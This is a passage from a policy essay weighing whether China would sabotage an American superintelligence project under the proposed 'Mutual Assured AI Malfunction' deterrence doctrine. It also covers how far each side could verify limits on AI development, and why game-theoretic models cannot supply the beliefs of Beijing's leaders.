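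If China could neither catch up nor accept American dominance, sabotage would be another option. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang is an AI entrepreneur.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They reason that the country leading in AI endangers others whether it loses control of its AI or keeps control and uses it to dominate them. Its rivals would therefore start by spying on its project. They could then tamper with the project's data or software, attack its power and cooling systems, and, as a late resort, fire missiles at its data centres. Since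 large data centres are hard to protect, each government would expect its own project to fail and would not attempt it.

They had in mind 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. China might then have only weeks to decide whether to attack.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak on this point because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, while MAIM requires a government to judge how close a secret project is to success and strike before it gets there. The American political scientist Jason Ross Arnold made a similar objection in 2025, arguing that rivals would struggle to observe progress towards superintelligence. They could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

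Secrecy also weakens the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong, which would help hide sabotage. But engineers who blamed a software fault would repair it and try again, and American leaders who didn't know about the attack would not be deterred by it. Open attacks would make the threat clearer but bring a greater risk of war.

Other writers accept that China might attack but doubt that the threat would keep the peace. Katzke and Futerman see a dilemma for Washington. If spies can steal the project's work, China can keep up, and if they can't, China has more reason to use force. An essay in the Cairo Review warns that Beijing might move against Taiwan, where American companies have their best chips made, if it thought those companies were close to AGI. It gives no evidence that Chinese officials are considering this.

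None of the Chinese statements described in earlier sections contains a threat of sabotage, including the essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. This is only weak evidence that Beijing has no plans for it, because a government planning covert attacks would not announce them. But MAIM would need Beijing to make its threat clear, and it has not done so in these statements.

War games offer some support for the fear of conflict. Katzke and Futerman cite an exercise, described by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues in 2024, in which players who were behind in the race regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Such a game can show which moves people find tempting under pressure. It is weak evidence of what Xi would do unless the people playing China know how his government makes decisions, and even retired Chinese officials would face no real consequences for their choices in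 a game.

### Limits that each side can check

Inspections would help most in an assurance game, where China wants to hold back but fears that America will cheat. In a prisoner's dilemma, China would want to race even if it were sure America had stopped. An agreement would then need penalties for cheating or rewards for compliance as well as inspections.

The worked example shows roughly how good inspections would have to be. Suppose one racer creates a 12% risk and two create 15%. China would keep its side of an agreement if it thought the chance of American cheating was below about 44%. If the loss from falling behind were 40, that threshold would drop to about 7%. Chinese leaders would therefore need more intrusive inspections the more they feared an American lead. American laboratories would probably resist such inspections most when they had the most to hide.

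Repeated dealings can help both governments hold back, because each can threaten to race if it catches the other racing. Abraham and colleagues found that this works best when both expect many more rounds and earn good returns from slower development. An acceleration would weaken the threat, because if AGI might arrive this year, a country that cheated could win before its rival had time to punish it.

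Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would fail because armies want the abilities it would ban and nobody could verify compliance. The claim about verification is too sweeping. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use at large data centres, so a cap on the biggest training runs might be checkable. They would find it much harder to tell whether a laboratory was using its existing chips to automate research.

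Conditional restraint would be hardest if the United States sped up secretly through better software. Beijing might not know how far behind it was or what to ask inspectors to look for. If the American lead were visible and the limit applied to large training runs, Chinese negotiators could at least name a threshold and say what they wanted in return.

### Why a model can't supply Beijing's beliefs

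These models depend on assumptions about danger and reward that the researchers chose. Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same risks and rewards. Roussel and colleagues treat the harm a catastrophe would do as a fact. They also argue that concern about it is rising, but they draw mostly on American polls, Western scientists, and American and British policy. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. This doesn't make their mathematics wrong, but it is a reason for caution in applying their optimism to China.

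It is also hard to infer what China's leaders believe from what China does. If Beijing raced, its leaders might think the danger was tiny, or that it was large but falling behind would be worse. They might also have misjudged how close the Americans were.

Chinese leaders may not count the same things as catastrophes. Chen's essay was mostly about threats to the Party's rule and to national security. If Xi believed that American superintelligence would end Party rule, he might put the harm of falling behind at 100, the same as a catastrophe. In the worked example, racing would then be the better choice at any total risk short of certainty. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and a Chinese leader could reason similarly.

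The models also treat China as a single player. But the Standing Committee would hear competing estimates from officials and scientists, some with budgets or careers at stake, and their influence could affect its decision more than the quality of their estimates.

Past behaviour offers a few hints about the inputs. For example, Beijing's refusal of Nvidia's H200 chips implies that it thinks it would lose little by falling behind. Mateusz, who studied the question for the research group Convergence Analysis, wrote in early 2025 that the Party had stated no clear view on pursuing AI that would give one country a decisive advantage. He warned that an American attempt to build such a system could prompt China to start its own. An American acceleration could therefore change the beliefs that a model would need to predict China's response.
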